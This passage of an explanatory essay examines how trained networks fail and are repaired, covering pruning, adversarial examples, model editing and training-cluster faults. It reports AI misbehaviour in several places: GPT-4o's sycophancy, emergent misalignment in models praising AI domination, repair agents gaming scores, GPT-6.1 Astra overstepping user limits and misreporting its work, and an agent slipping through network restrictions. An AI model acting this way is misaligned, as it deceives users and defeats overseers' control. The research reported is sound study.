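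Slow programming therefore still limits how quickly companies can put a model to use, and it limits the programs that run the training. It limits the model's abilities much less. The best index score rose by about 30 points between September 2024 and September 2026, which no plausible rise in programmers' output explains. For a forecast of machine intelligence, the slow human work that matters most is now deciding what counts as success in each kind of task and building a reliable check for it.

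## How trained networks fail: gradually or suddenly

Lanier held that software breaks before it bends, and Kurzweil replied that self-organizing methods avoid this problem. The idea that neural networks fail gradually is older than their exchange. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton wrote in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, a chapter of a 1986 book that helped revive the field, that a network's recall "degrades gracefully both under degraded input and under damage".

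Researchers have since damaged networks' weights, altered their inputs slightly, and given them inputs unlike their training data. Networks did well on some of these tests and very badly on others, so Lanier's phrase has to be judged separately for each test.

### Why spreading knowledge out should help

The 1986 chapter uses a tiny network that links the sight of a rose to its smell. It has four input units and four output units, and each output unit multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the results. For one output unit, the rose's appearance is 1, −1, −1, 1 and the weights are 0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.25:

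(0.25 × 1) + (−0.25 × −1) + (−0.25 × −1) + (0.25 × 1) = 1

Blanking one input or cutting one connection lowers the total to 0.75, so the output is weaker but still in the right direction. If 4,000 connections contributed equally, cutting one would lower the total by 1/4,000. But deleting one character from an ordinary program often stops it from running.

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), another chapter of the book, explains how a network can store many things this way. Learning a new item changes a very large number of weights very slightly. Each weight helps to store many items, so no memory is stored in one place. The small changes add up for the new item and mostly cancel out for unrelated ones.

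The argument also covers faulty inputs. An index that finds records by their properties fails if the query contains an error. McClelland and colleagues described a simulated memory of 27 fictional gang members that retrieves whoever matches the query best, so a query with a wrong detail still finds the right person unless the error makes somebody else a better match.

The arithmetic also depends on each connection contributing a similar amount to the total. Cutting a connection changes the total by its weight times its input. If one of these products is much larger than the rest, losing it ruins the answer, and ordinary training does not guarantee that the products stay small.

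### Removing and rounding many weights

Developers often remove weights from a finished network so that it needs fewer computing resources to run, which tests the damage claim on a large scale. They usually measure the effect with perplexity, *e* raised to the power of the average loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of removing weights from LLaMA-2-7B, an older Meta model with 7 billion weights. SparseGPT removes weights in a single step, while the paper's own method removes them in stages and retrains a small part of the network after each stage.

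| Weights removed | Perplexity, all at once | Perplexity, in stages with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| 60% | 10.2 | 7.7 |
| 70% | 27.8 | 11.0 |
| 80% | 119 | 14.2 |
| 90% | 1,369 | 21.0 |

Deleting half of a model's weights does modest harm. Beyond about 60% the damage accelerates, although the model doesn't stop working at any single point. The method of choosing which weights to delete matters a great deal, since simply deleting the smallest 70% raised perplexity to about 50,000.

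Perplexity understates the decline. The intact model averaged 60% on seven multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 36%. With 80% of its weights removed at once, it scored 33%, no better than guessing. Even the retrained model scored only 39% with 90% of its weights removed, so it had lost nearly all of the ability these tests measure, while its perplexity had only quadrupled.

Larger networks tolerate losing more of their weights. *SparseGPT* (2023) reports that models with about 175 billion weights could lose 50% to 60% of them with little change in accuracy. In newer results, removing 70% of the weights at once multiplied perplexity by 5.1 in LLaMA-2-7B but by only 4.0 in the 13-billion-weight version.

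The 1986 chapter described random losses, whereas developers in these experiments try to remove unimportant weights, and retraining repairs some of the damage. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity of 5,619 after losing 95% of its weights in one 15-minute operation, but 13.5 after ten hours of gradual removal and training on four processors. The second result shows that a network can work with far fewer weights, not that it can withstand losing them suddenly.

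Rounding is a milder kind of damage because it changes every weight a little. Storing a weight in 4 bits instead of 16 leaves it 16 possible values instead of 65,536. The errors should largely cancel, according to the 1986 argument. Yu, Wang and colleagues found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) that simple rounding could compete with the best methods available, but only if they kept a few extreme values at high precision.

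Lanier's phrase is wrong about damage spread across many weights. A trained network can run nearly as well after losing half its weights, which nobody would expect of an operating system that had lost half its lines of code.

### Removing one weight

Trained networks usually get worse gradually as weights are removed, but a few weights are exceptions. Yu and colleagues found that deleting a single weight could raise a language model's perplexity a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. Apple, where the researchers worked, reports that removing thousands of other unusual weights from Llama-7B, including larger ones, did little harm.

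Apple's explanation fits the arithmetic of the rose example. The critical weight, in one of the early layers, produces an enormous signal, and connections that skip layers carry it through the rest of the network. The signal lowers the probability of common words such as "the" and "of", and without it those words crowd out the meaningful ones. The products in the sum were therefore far from equal, and one of them affected nearly every word the model produced.

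Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. In OLMo-1B, which has 1.28 billion weights, deleting a few of the critical ones raised perplexity 3,663-fold and cut accuracy on a science quiz from 61% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but its quiz accuracy fell only from 73% to 61%. A model seems able to choose among four fixed answers even after damage that ruins its ability to write new text. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions caused the largest internal spikes in all 1,000 text samples, so the weakness doesn't depend on particular inputs.

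Perplexity became far worse in five models, but deleting the largest weights of five others had no measurable effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that some models don't have this weakness. They may be right, but their evidence is weak because they searched for critical weights in those five by size, and Apple had found that the critical weight need not be the largest. One of the five unaffected models was Llama-3.2-3B. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that the instruction-tuned version of this model answered correctly until the researchers disabled a small set of critical neurons, after which it produced repetitive, meaningless text.

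Random damage is closer to the kind the 1986 chapter discussed. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials in which researchers flipped random bits in a model's stored weights, as a memory fault might. Most trials left perplexity near normal, but in 26, or 5.2%, it rose above 100, and the worst reached 6,442. The researchers traced some of these collapses to a single bit. According to *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025), changing the signs of two well-chosen weights is enough to collapse Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion weights, while random sign changes do far less damage.

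Some networks get worse gradually and then fail suddenly. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025), researchers disabled more and more neurons in two models that answer questions about pictures. Both models' language gradually worsened, then collapsed completely at a threshold, which came at step 5 for one model and step 1,200 for the other.

Lanier was right about a tiny fraction of a network's weights. This is less of a problem in practice because Yu and colleagues could find the critical weights by running the model once, and engineers can give those few weights extra protection. An ordinary program has far more critical lines than a network has critical weights.

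### Small changes to the input

Networks do much worse when someone makes a small, carefully chosen change to their input. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. In the best-known case, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, an image classifier labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change too small for people to notice.

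Ian Goodfellow and colleagues gave the standard explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They argued that networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation", meaning their outputs behave too much like the weighted sum in the rose example.

Suppose a classifier answers "panda" when a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values is above zero, and one photograph scores 0.5. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Someone changes each pixel value by 0.01, which moves the sum by 0.0001 per pixel. If the changes are random, most of them cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 0.01. If each change goes in the direction that lowers the sum, they all add up:

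10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

The score falls from 0.5 to −0.5 and the classifier no longer labels the picture "panda", although no pixel changed by more than it did in the random case. The gap between the two cases widens as pictures get larger.

| Pixel values | Typical effect of random changes | Effect of chosen changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 100 |

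Spreading a decision over many inputs therefore protects a network against random noise but exposes it to noise designed to fool it. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that a network can resist random noise and still be vulnerable to attack. The attacker exploits the exception in the 1986 chapter by making the input match the wrong memory.

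A real network is more complex than a single weighted sum, but an attacker can still find the harmful direction by using backpropagation to compute how the loss changes with each pixel instead of each weight. The attacker changes every pixel by a fixed amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. The attack takes one pass through the network.

In one of Goodfellow's tests on handwritten digits, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes were a quarter of each pixel's full range, so people could see them, but the digits stayed legible. Much smaller changes cause errors on photographs. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for changes of 2 to 32 levels on a 256-level brightness scale. This failure is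 sudden, because even the smallest change produced an error rate of at least 63%, and making it 16 times larger added at most six percentage points.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate altered pictures during training and teach the network the correct labels. It takes a lot of computation and only partly works. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported a record of about 74% accuracy under a strong standard attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small, simple pictures that the best undefended classifiers label almost perfectly when the pictures are unaltered. Larger networks and more data raised accuracy under attack, but the projected gains levelled off at about 90%. People also scored about 90% on the attacked pictures, because some of the changes had altered what the picture showed. The test itself therefore accounts for part of the shortfall, but after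 ten years of work the best network was still about 16 points below people.

Lanier's phrase fits adversarial examples well. In one respect they are worse than the crashes he complained about, because users notice a crash, while a fooled classifier gives a confident answer. Adversarial examples matter most where somebody gains by fooling the system, as with spam filters or fraud detection, and may never come up for a classifier that sorts holiday photographs.

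### Inputs unlike the training data

Most systems face a less hostile problem, distribution shift, where the inputs in use differ from the training data. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a standard test for it, ImageNet-C, which applies 75 computer-generated corruptions, such as blur and noise, to ImageNet pictures.

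Hendrycks and Dietterich found that image classifiers hardly improved in relative robustness between AlexNet, from 2012, and ResNet, from 2015. Relative robustness measures how much a classifier's error rate rises when pictures are corrupted. Suppose an older classifier gets 40% of clean pictures and 70% of corrupted ones wrong, and a newer one gets 24% and 54% wrong. The newer one is better on both, but corruption still raises each classifier's error rate by 30 percentage points.

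*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes researchers who think that such tests understate robustness in many uses, because they treat the classifier as if it has no information about the corruption, even when it encounters the same one repeatedly. A camera with a scratched lens, for example, produces the same flaw in every picture, so a system could adjust to it.

A shift can be much subtler than blur. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as possible. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on them. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder pictures rather than to years of tuning on the old test. Classifiers that did better on the old test also did better on the new one, by an even wider margin, so the decline was predictable as well as gradual.

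More varied training data greatly narrowed some of these gaps. In 2021 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. They compared it with ResNet-101, which was trained on ImageNet's own photographs and scored the same on the original test.

| Test pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet test | 76% | 76% |
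| Recht's new photographs | 64% | 70% |
| Everyday objects in unusual positions and settings | 33% | 72% |
| Sketches | 25% | 60% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have thought the two networks equally good. But CLIP had probably seen many sketches among its 400 million pictures, so they were hardly a shift for it. Varied data seems to work mainly by widening the range of familiar inputs, and the result is little evidence of what happens outside that range. But much less of ordinary life falls outside it for a system trained on much of the internet.

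Language models face the same problem when someone rewrites a familiar question. For a 2025 test called MATH-Perturb, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues took 279 of the hardest problems from a standard mathematics test and edited them slightly so that the original solution method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower than on the original problems, and a reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about 13 points lower. The models sometimes applied the method they had learned without checking that it still fitted, much as MYCIN applied its antibiotic rule to the cholera patient. Both models date from 2024 and are far behind the best of 2026, so the size of the drop may be out of date.

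Under distribution shift, Lanier's phrase is mostly wrong about average performance. A fall of 11 to 16 points is a serious loss, but the system still does most of what it did before, while XCON couldn't configure even a closely related computer until it was given new rules. The phrase is closer to the truth about individual answers, because a model that applies the wrong method to an edited problem is usually completely wrong, and its answer can look as good as a correct one.

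Long tasks can turn a gradual decline in reliability at each step into a sudden drop in the share of jobs finished. Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and repairs code over many steps, needs 200 steps to finish a job, and any mistake ruins it. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it finishes about 82% of its jobs. If an unfamiliar codebase lowers its accuracy per step to 99%, it finishes about 13%. Real agents can run tests, notice mistakes and try again, so they should lose less than this. How suddenly an agent fails in unfamiliar work depends heavily on whether it can detect its own errors.

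## Finding and fixing faults in a trained network

Even when a system detects its mistakes, somebody still has to remove the cause. Programmers have an established routine for this. Suppose a customer complains that a disk drive arrived without a cable, which could happen with the invented expert system once it had rule D. A maintainer re-enters the order, follows the rules as the engine applies them, and sees that rule C covers only the main cabinet. She adds a rule for the second cabinet and reruns old orders to check that the results are still correct.

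Developers repair a network in the same four steps, but each step is less exact.

| Step | Ordinary program | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | Find an input that triggers the fault | Collect many failures and estimate how often the fault occurs |
| Locate | Trace the run to a faulty line | Look for a likely cause in the training data, the objective or the network's internal signals |
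| Change | Rewrite the line | Retrain on new examples, or edit some weights |
| Check | Rerun the tests | Measure the failure rate again, and everything else the change may have affected |

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. If a fault appears in 2% of answers, 50 tries will miss it about a third of the time. Confirming that a repair has halved the rate to 1% takes roughly 2,300 answers from each version of the model. Locating the cause is harder still, because no one can find a fault by reading a network's weights. Programmers can at least read ordinary software, which Brooks called invisible because it has no natural shape to draw.

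### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to work this way in public after an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. At the time 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

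The fault came from training. In one stage, a program rates the model's responses using multiple reward signals and makes the higher-rated responses more likely. Developers had tested several changes separately and then combined them. One change added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

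In an invented example, the main signal scores a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks score the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 1.0.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on clicks | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

Moving the weights from the first row to the second does no visible harm, because training still favours the frank answer, but a second change of the same size makes training favour flattery.

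The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against the company's written specification, which has a section on avoiding sycophancy.

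The repair took about two days. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and then restored the previous version of the model rather than correcting the faulty weights. Afterwards the company began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, much as programmers write a test for each bug they fix.

Changes that are harmless on their own can also cause faults together in ordinary software, as rules C and D did. To find which changes are responsible, a programmer can undo some of them and rerun a test in seconds, whereas OpenAI would need a new round of training for each combination, and ten changes have 1,024 combinations.

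### Editing one fact

Some researchers try to avoid retraining by editing the weights that hold a particular fact. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, explain the usual method with a model that completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French". To make it answer "English", the editor first finds the word and the layer whose internal signal most affects the answer. The word is usually the last one in the person's name. If *k* is the signal entering that layer and *W* stands for the layer's weights, the layer's output is *Wk*. The editor searches for an output *m* that would make the model answer "English", and then for a change Δ that brings

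(*W* + Δ)*k*

as close as possible to *m* while disturbing unrelated facts as little as possible.

Early tests of model editing reported success rates of about 96%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found 38.5% when they asked questions in the ordinary way. The earlier tests had fed the model the correct answer word by word and stopped it at the correct length, so it got credit for answers it would not have produced unaided. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, the number of rules XCON's maintainers changed in about four months, the success rate fell to about 10%.

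Even a successful edit often leaves the model inconsistent. If the footballer Lionel Messi changes teams, his league and country of residence may change too. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether edited models accounted for such consequences, counting only edits that had worked and related facts the model had known beforehand. Average accuracy was between 38% and 66%. Facts about popular subjects were especially hard to update consistently, probably because more of the model's other knowledge depends on them.

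In a simpler test, Liu and colleagues checked whether the edited model still understood the word "not". The table gives results for MEMIT, a common editing method, on a model with 8 billion weights. The percentages cover many facts, and the Darrieux example illustrates them.

| The edit stated | The question | Share answering "English" |
|---|---|---|
| Her language is English | Her language is… | 98% |
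| Her language is English | Her language is not… | 69% |
| Her language is not English | Her language is not… | 98% |
| Her language is not English | Her language is… | 82% |

The edit seems to have taught the model to associate the name with the word "English" but not much about how the two are related. Liu and colleagues say that all nine methods they tried collapsed on all four collections of facts, but this is too strong, because on one collection the model edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to the "not" question only 6% of the time. Small language models also handle negation badly without editing, so editing may not have caused all of the errors.

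Researchers have partly explained why an edit fails to spread. To name the prime minister's party, a model first has to recall who the prime minister is and then which party that person belongs to. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that the second step fails if its fact is stored in an earlier layer than the first, because signals pass through the layers in order and have already passed that one. Writing the new fact into several layers helps, but makes some of the model's other answers worse. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes another improvement, which traces the path of the model's reasoning and adapts the weights along it.

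In the 2023 tests, Cohen and colleagues found that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the model's weights. On Meta's LLaMA, this simpler method beat the leading editing method by 29 points. Developers can therefore keep facts that change often in a database and give them to the model when needed. This avoids weight editing for facts, but developers can't correct a bad habit such as flattery by changing a database entry.

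### Narrow training with broad effects

Retraining a model on narrow examples can change its behavior far beyond them, whereas weight edits spread too little. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no comment. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this effect "emergent misalignment". It was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1, at about 50%, and nearly absent in weaker models.

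In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply. A model that learns to slip flaws into a stranger's code may be learning to act as a malicious character, and it then acts as that character when answering other questions too.

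The result comes from eight questions, with another model judging the answers, and Betley and colleagues warn that it may not predict practical harm. It is still evidence against narrow retraining as a safe way to repair a network. Training is useful because its effects spread to cases outside the examples. Developers want a correction to carry over to related cases and change nothing else, but they can't specify in advance which cases are related.

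Simple changes to the training procedure have not separated learning the narrow task from behaving badly elsewhere. Betley and colleagues found that stopping the training early would not separate them. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no run in which the model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. They also found that a model's internal signals before the narrow training could partly predict which questions would later get bad answers, which might eventually let developers test for the damage in advance.

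The damage is also fairly easy to undo. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) realigned a misaligned model by training it on a few hundred harmless examples.

### What interpretability can locate

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal signals, so it could supply the missing step of locating a fault. One common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite the signals as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature matches one recognisable idea.

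Wang and colleagues compared the features of a model before and after it became misaligned. Several features associated with unpleasant characters had grown stronger. One, which they named the "toxic persona", controlled the bad behaviour most strongly and could predict whether a model would show it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, made the same kind of comparison on four models with public weights. Strengthening single features made healthy models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate back almost to normal. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

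This comes close to ordinary debugging. The researchers found a cause, confirmed it by switching it on and off, and traced it to a plausible source. But they knew which fault they were looking for, and they had a healthy copy of the model for comparison. A developer with a new model that sometimes misreports its work may have neither advantage. A feature also locates a fault much less precisely than a line of code does. Suppressing it stops the behaviour without showing which weights produced it or what else those weights do.

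Finding the cause of a known fault also does not show that the network has no others. Interpretability researchers have no complete list of what a network has learned, so when they find no dangerous feature, they may have missed one.

### Formal verification and its limits

Formal verification can rule out certain faults completely. A verifier is a program that proves a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated range. For an image classifier, the condition might be that no picture within a small distance of a given panda photograph gets a different label. A successful proof rules out every adversarial example in that range, including ones nobody has thought of.

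The difficulty comes from the simple units that many networks use, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a network might have one input, *x*, between −1 and 1, and two such units. The first outputs *x* when *x* is positive, and the second outputs −*x* when *x* is negative. The network adds them, and the verifier has to prove that the total stays below 1.5. Each unit can reach 1, so a quick check that bounds them separately shows only that the total is at most 2, which is not enough. If the verifier treats positive and negative *x* separately, one unit is zero in each case, so the total is at most 1 and the proof succeeds.

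Each unit that could be either on or off doubles the number of possible cases, so 300 such units give 2^300, or about 10^90. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a network's properties is NP-complete in general, which means that no known method avoids this growth in the worst case. They still verified properties of 300-unit networks built for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Verifiers, like integer-programming solvers, use quickly computed bounds to rule out most cases without examining them.

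Better methods have greatly extended what verification can handle. An annual competition runs every tool on comparable hardware, with problems in standard formats. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a round with eight teams and 25 sets of problems, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, cover the next round. The developers of α,β-CROWN, a leading entrant in past years, say that it can handle image networks with millions of weights. LLaMA-2-7B, small for a language model, has 7 billion. The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the network's size, because it also increases as the range of inputs widens, and large networks are usually verified only for tiny changes around one input.

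Even a much faster verifier would not have caught the GPT-4o fault, because a verifier can only check a condition written as a mathematical formula, and nobody has a formula for sycophancy. Verification is therefore most useful for small networks with precise duties, such as a controller in an aircraft, and of little use for a general assistant.

### Automated repair of known faults

Testing and retraining remain the main way to repair large models, and there is good evidence that they work on measurable faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to fix ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed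 training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a small model, and shared the scores.

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the remaining gap a method closed on each test:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Each fault had three to five tests, and a method was scored on how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed on each. Raising a test score from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, closes half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these results (the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers), so a method that closed half the gap on each of three tests scored 0.5, but one that closed 90% on two and nothing on the third scored zero. This kept the agents from scoring well by fixing a single test, which was important because methods tuned on only one test did not carry over to others.

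On all ten faults, the leading method improved the model on another test the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. At about $4 an hour per agent, a full run cost less than $1,000, excluding the processors used for training.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the ideas covered. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The humans had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning an unchanged method to get a better score by chance.

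The repairs were often partial. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. A test on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, went better. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours finding training data, and about 2,400 examples brought the early version's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The early version had already received some training in good behaviour, and the audit covered the same ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

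Chen and colleagues say that their method does not work on new or rare faults that have no test. It would also take longer if a fault appeared only in jobs that last for days. On one processor, 150 half-hour trials take about three days, but 150 two-day trials take 300 days.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests revealed a fault that it had not fixed in time. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable at reporting what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*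 adds that it did worse than the previous model on two safety evaluations. Both articles mostly relay a Wall Street Journal report, which did not name the evaluations.

The fault may be hard to remove because it is closely related to a behavior OpenAI wanted. The new model was better at avoiding "laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. An agent that pushes past obstacles will sometimes push past one that a person put there deliberately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). A programmer would write a rule to separate deliberate obstacles from other obstacles, whereas OpenAI has to find training examples that teach the difference without bringing the laziness back. When it shelved the model, OpenAI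 was still planning to investigate what had caused the decline.

OpenAI handled this fault better than the one in GPT-4o, because its tests caught it before release. But the fault delayed the product, and no date was set for the repair.

### Whether opacity slows capability or trust

The opacity of trained networks has slowed their trustworthy use much more than it has slowed their gains in capability. Training needs only a score and a way to tell which adjustments improve it, so nobody has to know where an ability sits in the weights. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising while researchers still struggled to change single facts reliably. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, although it was more capable than its predecessor.

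Better average performance is not enough for a hospital to let an agent change patients' records unsupervised. The hospital also needs to know which mistakes the agent will make, and that fixing one will not cause another. People can check an ordinary program by reading its code as well as testing it. For a trained network, they have only tests, interpretability results on a few known faults, and proofs about small networks, none of which reveals faults that nobody has thought to look for.

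Still, opacity can hold back capability in two ways. Small lapses add up over long jobs, so faults that developers can't remove may stop an able agent from finishing the work unsupervised. Developers may also stop training. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI paused tool-using work on its most capable systems, including training, after an agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. The gap was in ordinary software and OpenAI could presumably close it quickly, so pausing all such work suggests that the company could not predict what its agents would do with the next gap.

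Unreadable weights are a weak reason to move Moravec's or Kurzweil's dates later unless such pauses become long or common. They are a stronger reason to expect a delay between when a machine can first do a job and when people let it work alone.

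## The ordinary software behind large training runs

The fault in GPT-6.1 Astra was in behaviour the network had learned. Training a network also depends on ordinary handwritten code, with all its technical debt, and that code has to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. If failures wasted most of that time, cheap hardware would not be enough to produce the network, and the old objection about software would apply to training too.

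### Why one failure stops every chip

Developers spread a large network and its training examples over many chips. In each step, every chip computes how its share of the examples should change the weights, the chips combine their results, and they all update their weights together. No chip can start the next step until the slowest has finished. If one chip stops, the operators usually restart the whole job from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and everything else the program needs to continue.

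Failures become more frequent as the number of chips grows. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the models, counts 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 chips. That is about one interruption for every 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, that a single chip runs. If chips fail independently at this rate, a run on *N* chips fails every 50,000/*N* hours on average.

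Checkpoints limit the damage, but saving too often wastes time and saving too rarely means repeating more work. The share of time lost is roughly

*s*/*i* + *i*/(2*f*) + *r*/*f*

where *s* is the pause for each save, *i* the interval between saves, *f* the time between failures and *r* the time to restart. The middle term is repeated work, since a failure comes on average halfway between two saves. The first two terms have their smallest total when *i* = √(2*sf*). The table assumes that a save takes 10 seconds and a restart takes 10 minutes.

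| Chips | Time between failures | Best interval between saves | Lost to saving and repeated work | Lost to restarts | Useful time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 hours | 32 minutes | 1% | 0.3% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 5 hours | 10 minutes | 3% | 3% | 93% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 3 minutes | 11% | 33% | 56% |

At 100,000 chips most of the loss comes from restarts, so faster saving helps much less than faster recovery.

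Real failure rates vary widely. According to *TrainMover* (2024), Meta reported a failure every 7.9 hours on a job with only 1,024 chips, about six times the per-chip failure rate of the Llama 3 training run.

### The record from 2022 to 2026

Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, on 992 chips and published the logbook. *OPT* (2022) reports that hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts in two months, plus an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, and that staff removed over 100 machines from the run. For each manual restart, they paused the run, tested the machines, removed any they suspected were faulty and resumed from the last checkpoint. The loss also diverged at times, shooting up instead of falling. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, counts more than 40 interruptions in a two-week period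 of Meta's records.

The Llama 3 run used more than 16 times as many chips as the OPT-175B run, but hardware interrupted it only about three times as often per day. Each chip therefore ran about five times as long between hardware interruptions. Its staff also had much less to do, since only three interruptions in 54 days needed significant manual work.

*MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a training run at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, that lasted several weeks on more than 10,000 chips and restarted over 100 times. The company's software found and fixed over 90% of the faults automatically. Detecting and diagnosing a failure took less than ten minutes on average, and the run recovered its lost progress within 15 minutes. To save a checkpoint, each chip copies its data into its machine's memory in a few seconds and resumes training while another process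 writes the copy to permanent storage.

ByteDance later cut the pause for saving a run's progress to 0.02 seconds on 16,384 chips, compared with 13 seconds for a standard method, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A run can therefore save after every step and lose less than 1% of its speed. One three-month job on 9,600 chips did useful work for up to 97% of that time.

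*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 chips, with 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers.

| Run | Chips | Interruptions | Useful time |
|---|---|---|---|
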